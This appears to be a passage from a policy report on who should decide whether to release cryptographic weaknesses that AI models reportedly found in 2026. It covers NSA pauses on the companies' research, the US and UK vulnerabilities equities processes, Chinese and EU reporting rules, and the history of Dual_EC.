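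Wang argues that the NSA knew by 2015 of an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves, and reports that Menezes suspects the same. The agency's 2015 list required elliptic curves at an estimated 192-bit security level, but accepted RSA and ordinary Diffie–Hellman at 128 bits. Quantum computers don't explain that difference well, since they threaten all three. The NSA also long resisted hybrids that pair an elliptic curve with a lattice method, which would make sense if it thought the curve added little. Wang also doubts that an agency surprised by a new attack could so soon be confident that the attack wouldn't extend to 384-bit curves.

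Each clue has a more ordinary explanation. The NSA said in 2015 that old RSA systems would last longer than it had planned, which is a reason to accept them. Its stated objections to hybrids were complexity and efficiency. Wang wrote before the companies said they had found the weaknesses "in recent months" and reported them promptly. The agency may therefore have had longer to study them than Wang assumed.

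Other evidence bears only weakly on the theory that the NSA already knew of the flaws. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that US agencies credited the discoveries to American companies, but an agency with prior knowledge would have had good reason to do the same. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced the standard curves' seeds to timestamps. This counts against a deliberate backdoor, but the NSA could have discovered a general weakness without planting one.

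The theory is plausible, but it mostly explains old decisions after the fact. If it is right, the NSA kept the attack secret for at least 11 years, longer than any of the GCHQ gaps but shorter than the gap for differential cryptanalysis.

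## Who decides what is released, and when

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government decided in private what the public would learn about the withheld weaknesses. The companies describe "close consultation on what to disclose and when", but neither they nor the government has explained who made the final decision.

### How authority worked in 2026

Anthropic largely handled the disclosure of its first cryptographic findings itself. According to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of its work to the US government and industry. It posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list when it published the results in July. Disclosure was fairly easy because nobody was using HAWK. The company left open what should happen if a model found a practical attack on a system in use.

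The government soon took a larger role. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that their work on the mathematics behind encryption was moving faster than expected. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

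VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says they did. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October, and Google's work reportedly nearly stopped in November. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with it. Anthropic still published its lattice papers on 30 November, so the pause evidently did not cover publishing all finished work.

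The NSA is now considering stricter rules. AI researchers might need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit what their customers' models could do. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

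A pause leaves fewer attacks for a thief to steal, but it also stops the companies from testing the methods people are moving to. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause could have used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field.

The government can also influence research through its power over model releases. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A company that hopes to release its next model has a strong reason to agree when the same officials ask it to pause some research, even if compliance is voluntary.

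### The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying and police work. The White House published the current rules for this Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017, six months after criminals and spies had begun using the NSA's leaked EternalBlue exploit. It works as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, one the public doesn't know about, submits it with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The NSA runs the office that receives submissions.
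2. That office tells the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with a stake in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
3. If an agency objects, specialists have seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State, Treasury and Commerce.
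5. An agency that loses the vote can appeal through the National Security Council, which advises the president.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the vendor within seven business days. If the decision is to keep it, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence and whether agencies could get the same information another way. It also considers the likely damage to American companies and foreign relations if the public learned that the government knew about the flaw.

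Some flaws are exempt, including those that a partner shared under an agreement restricting disclosure and those used in certain sensitive operations. Agencies must still report them to the board's chair. The public can't check how often agencies use the exemptions. In its first public count, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, but it did not say how many it had kept.

### Britain's version

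In 2018, GCHQ published its own process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, which starts from the presumption that disclosure is best. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies consider each flaw first, and an Equity Board with members from other parts of government takes the cases they can't settle. The hardest go to the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The criteria are whether anyone can fix the flaw, how much intelligence agencies need it, and how much harm it could do to British users. Officials review a decision to keep a flaw at least once a year, and an independent commissioner who has been a senior judge oversees the process.

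The NCSC's job is defence, but it is part of GCHQ, which also spies, so the British process depends on one agency to balance its two roles. The American process at least gives a vote to departments that don't spy.

GCHQ also exempts flaws that an ally has already considered and then shared. Britain was in roughly this position in December 2026. Martin reports that when journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, the NCSC's technology chief said those questions were "for NSA". Britain could confirm that the discovery was valid, but it apparently lacked the authority to decide whether to release it.

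### A mathematical method found by a company

The American rules define a vulnerability broadly enough that a weak elliptic curve might count. They require an agency that finds a flaw in an NSA-approved cryptographic function to report it to the NSA, which then submits it to the process. They also allow compromises between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling allies through classified channels or giving out protective advice without describing the flaw. The US government did both in December 2026, but no official has said whether the weaknesses went through the process.

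Even if they did, the process could decide only what the government does. The board has no power to stop Anthropic or OpenAI from publishing, or to make them publish. Both countries' processes are also designed for disclosure to a vendor who can write a patch. Britain exempts flaws in software that its maker no longer supports, because there is no way to get them fixed. A mathematical weakness has no vendor either, but people can protect themselves by switching methods, so exempting it would make little sense.

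Other American laws give the government only patchy control over a private discovery. It can classify information that it owns, produces or controls, which might include research done under a government contract but not mathematics that a company worked out alone. It can put a secrecy order on a patent application, but a company doesn't have to apply for a patent. Export rules mostly exempt published research. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code violated the right to free speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so it remains partly unsettled whether the government can require such a licence.

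### Reporting rules in China and the European Union

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Under the same rules, anyone who finds a flaw generally can't publish it before a patch is ready, and can't share an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

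The Log4Shell case showed that the ministry expected companies to report flaws to it promptly. Alibaba's engineer told Apache about the flaw, but the ministry reportedly learned of it only 15 days later, from someone else. It suspended Alibaba's cloud company from a threat-sharing partnership for six months. The penalty was mild, but Alibaba had only followed the normal practice of coordinated disclosure. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported that the ministry shares flaws with bodies linked to China's main civilian intelligence service. If so, Chinese hackers could learn of a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it.

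From 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer sends all three to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. More than 50 security experts objected to an earlier draft in 2023, warning that a collection of unpatched flaws would attract thieves and tempt governments to use the flaws themselves. The final law lets a response team delay passing on a report in exceptional cases.

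Neither the Chinese nor the European rules fit a mathematical discovery well. China's rules cover flaws in products, although a Chinese AI company that found a way to break elliptic curves would be unwise to assume it was exempt. The European duty begins only when a manufacturer knows about an attack, and an AI company that discovers a weakness in a curve doesn't manufacture the products that use it.

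### When the NSA reviewed cryptography papers

The idea that the NSA should see cryptographic research first is almost fifty years old. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that its cryptography conferences might break weapons export rules. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, and the NSA denied responsibility for the letter. At a symposium that October, Martin Hellman presented work by two of his students because a university lawyer thought a professor could better withstand a prosecution, though nobody was prosecuted in the end.

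In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an arrangement that academics might accept. The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which in 1981 recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask them to change or withhold material. Authors who disagreed could go to an advisory committee, but they could publish even if it advised against it. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that even voluntary restraints would damage research and that the NSA had not shown they were needed.

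Some researchers took part in the review system, and the NSA objected to few papers. But the system couldn't stop anyone determined to publish. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to release a paper on cipher design by its employee Ralph Merkle. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and Xerox dropped its objection to publication. By the 1990s researchers around the world were publishing freely, and the system had fallen out of use.

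The arrangement might work better today because the NSA could reach agreement with three companies more easily than with hundreds of professors. But it still wouldn't stop research abroad. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the current plan would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

### Dual_EC and the conflict of interest

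The NSA protects American secrets and reads other countries'. An attack on a common cipher matters to both jobs. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes Soghoian complaining that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. The strongest evidence that the conflict between these jobs has harmed the public is Dual_EC, a random number generator that the NSA promoted and NIST made a standard in 2006. Computers use such generators to create keys, so anyone who can predict the output can work out the keys.

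An example with small numbers shows how the design could hide a back door. Suppose the standard contains two public numbers, 5 and 10, and a generator holds the secret number 18. It outputs the remainder when 5^18 is divided by 23, which is 6. It then replaces its secret with the remainder of 10^18, which is 9. An outsider who sees the 6 shouldn't be able to find the 9. But suppose the standard's designer chose 10 because it is the remainder of 5^3. The designer can cube the output to get 216, then divide by 23 and take the remainder, which is the new secret, 9. From then on, the designer can predict everything the generator produces.

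Anyone could find the hidden 3 in this example. The real standard used points on an elliptic curve, so finding the hidden number meant solving the discrete logarithm problem. It also left 16 bits out of each output, so someone who knew the hidden number would have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do very quickly.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the danger in Dual_EC in 2007, but it remained a standard. In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption and had become the sole editor of a 2006 standard. NIST immediately advised against using Dual_EC and later withdrew it. Nobody has published proof that the NSA kept the hidden number, but that is the most plausible explanation.

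Others could exploit the same design. The network equipment maker Juniper had put Dual_EC in its firewalls with its own constant. In 2012 intruders replaced that constant, which probably let them decrypt customers' VPN traffic until Juniper found the change in 2015.

The affair also exposed how much NIST had depended on the NSA. In February 2014 NIST's director asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to bring in outside experts to examine how NIST made cryptographic standards. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, the committee concluded that NIST could seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to "reject it when warranted". NIST agreed that it needed more cryptographers of its own.

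In 2013, a White House review group recommended that the government support encryption standards and not undermine them. The group said it knew of no case in which the government had made widely available commercial software vulnerable in a way that helped criminals or foreign governments. emptywheel's *The NSA Review Group’s Non-Denial Denial on Encryption* objects that the group had no technical experts. The group also wanted to move the NSA's defensive staff into a separate agency. Instead, the NSA merged its defensive and spying divisions in 2016, though it created a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019.

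The best argument for giving the NSA a large role is its skill. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test top AI models and deal with an encryption crisis. The agency also sometimes puts defence ahead of spying. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a Windows flaw that let attackers forge elliptic-curve certificates, though the flaw would have been valuable for spying. In December 2026 it urged people to abandon methods that it might have preferred its targets to keep using.

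But the NSA's skill is a reason to consult it and doesn't show that it should decide alone. Such skill is also no longer as rare, since the companies found the weaknesses themselves and academic cryptographers assessed Anthropic's lattice papers in two weeks. The December warning was only partly against the agency's interests as a codebreaker, because if the agency has the method, it could still read old traffic and the traffic of anyone slow to switch.

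### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The most obvious independent source of advice is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which aims to advise on how to disclose a break and whom to tell. A post by Stephen Weis of Anthropic drew attention to the group's website. He later said that the group was not an Anthropic group and that he had not meant the post as an announcement.

Fourteen of its 21 members work at American universities. Four are at universities or institutes in Switzerland, Germany and France, one is in Singapore, and two are listed with companies. They serve in a personal capacity, and none is listed with a government or a Chinese institution. The group has great expertise in lattices, but some members have a stake in what they assess. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. People who know a scheme that well are hard to replace.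 Despite these interests, the group urged NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they were somewhat slower or larger.

Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the review group had not explained how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. The group could assess the lattice papers because Anthropic chose to share them. Its only published statement concerns those papers, so the public doesn't know whether any member has seen the withheld weaknesses.

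This limits how far the public can rely on what its members say. *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes one member, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, who said on 29 November that some rumours about AI labs breaking cryptography were exaggerated and others "flat out wrong". His statement was fair, but three days later the NSA announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. A review group would be more useful if companies promised to show it every serious finding and let it publish its conclusions without their approval.

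### Comparing the possible deciders

| Who decides | What they know | What might bias them | Legal power | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company | The method and how hard it was to find | Publicity, rivalry, and the need for government approval | It can publish or stay silent, within the law | Its owners, customers and courts |
| Outside cryptographers | How attacks improve and which methods are sound | Careers, and schemes they designed | None | Their reputations |
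| A national security agency | Classified research and rivals' abilities | The value of the attack for spying | Strong over secret government systems, uncertain over private research | Mostly secret oversight |
| A standards body such as NIST | Which products use the method and what could replace it | Reluctance to abandon its own standards | It can withdraw a standard, but can't control publication | Public comment and elected officials |
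| An international body | Whatever its members share | Rivalry between governments | None today | Its member governments |

No one on this list is well placed to make every decision. A standards body could decide which methods people should stop using, because that requires knowledge of products and an open explanation. It would need access to the finding, or at least a trusted assessment of it. The company, security officials and independent cryptographers should all take part in decisions about the method itself. The order should include a date for reconsidering the secrecy. Both equities processes require an annual review, but Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have announced no such date for the withheld weaknesses.

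An international body would have difficulty sharing the details of an attack, because telling every member government would inform those that wanted to use it as well as those that wanted to repair the damage. It could more easily agree on common dates for dropping weak cryptographic methods. Existing agreements don't set such dates. In 2015 a United Nations expert group asked countries to encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, but compliance is voluntary and the request includes no procedure.

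### Foreign users

Most people who depend on these methods live outside the United States and have no vote in its decisions. British officials learned of the discovery through classified channels, but a hospital in Brazil or a bank in India had to rely on the NSA's public advice. That advice was useful to everyone, although the agency wrote it mainly for American national security systems.

Geo News reports that the US government could also classify work by some non-American cryptographers, who would then be forbidden to see it. In a similar case in 1987, the US Army obtained a secrecy order on a patent application by Adi Shamir and two colleagues for work they had done in Israel and already discussed in public. Officials soon withdrew the order. Clearance rules would probably also make American companies give important research to American staff, even when a foreign colleague was better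 qualified.

Foreign governments can reduce their dependence by choosing their own methods. Germany's cybersecurity agency recommends FrodoKEM and McEliece, South Korea selected its own post-quantum algorithms in 2025, and China has asked for proposals. Using different methods protects against a failure of one family and against another Dual_EC, but it divides the few expert codebreakers among more schemes, so each gets less testing. Foreign users have better reasons to trust ML-KEM than they had to trust Dual_EC. A largely European team designed ML-KEM, and cryptographers from many countries spent years attacking it in public before NIST made it a standard.
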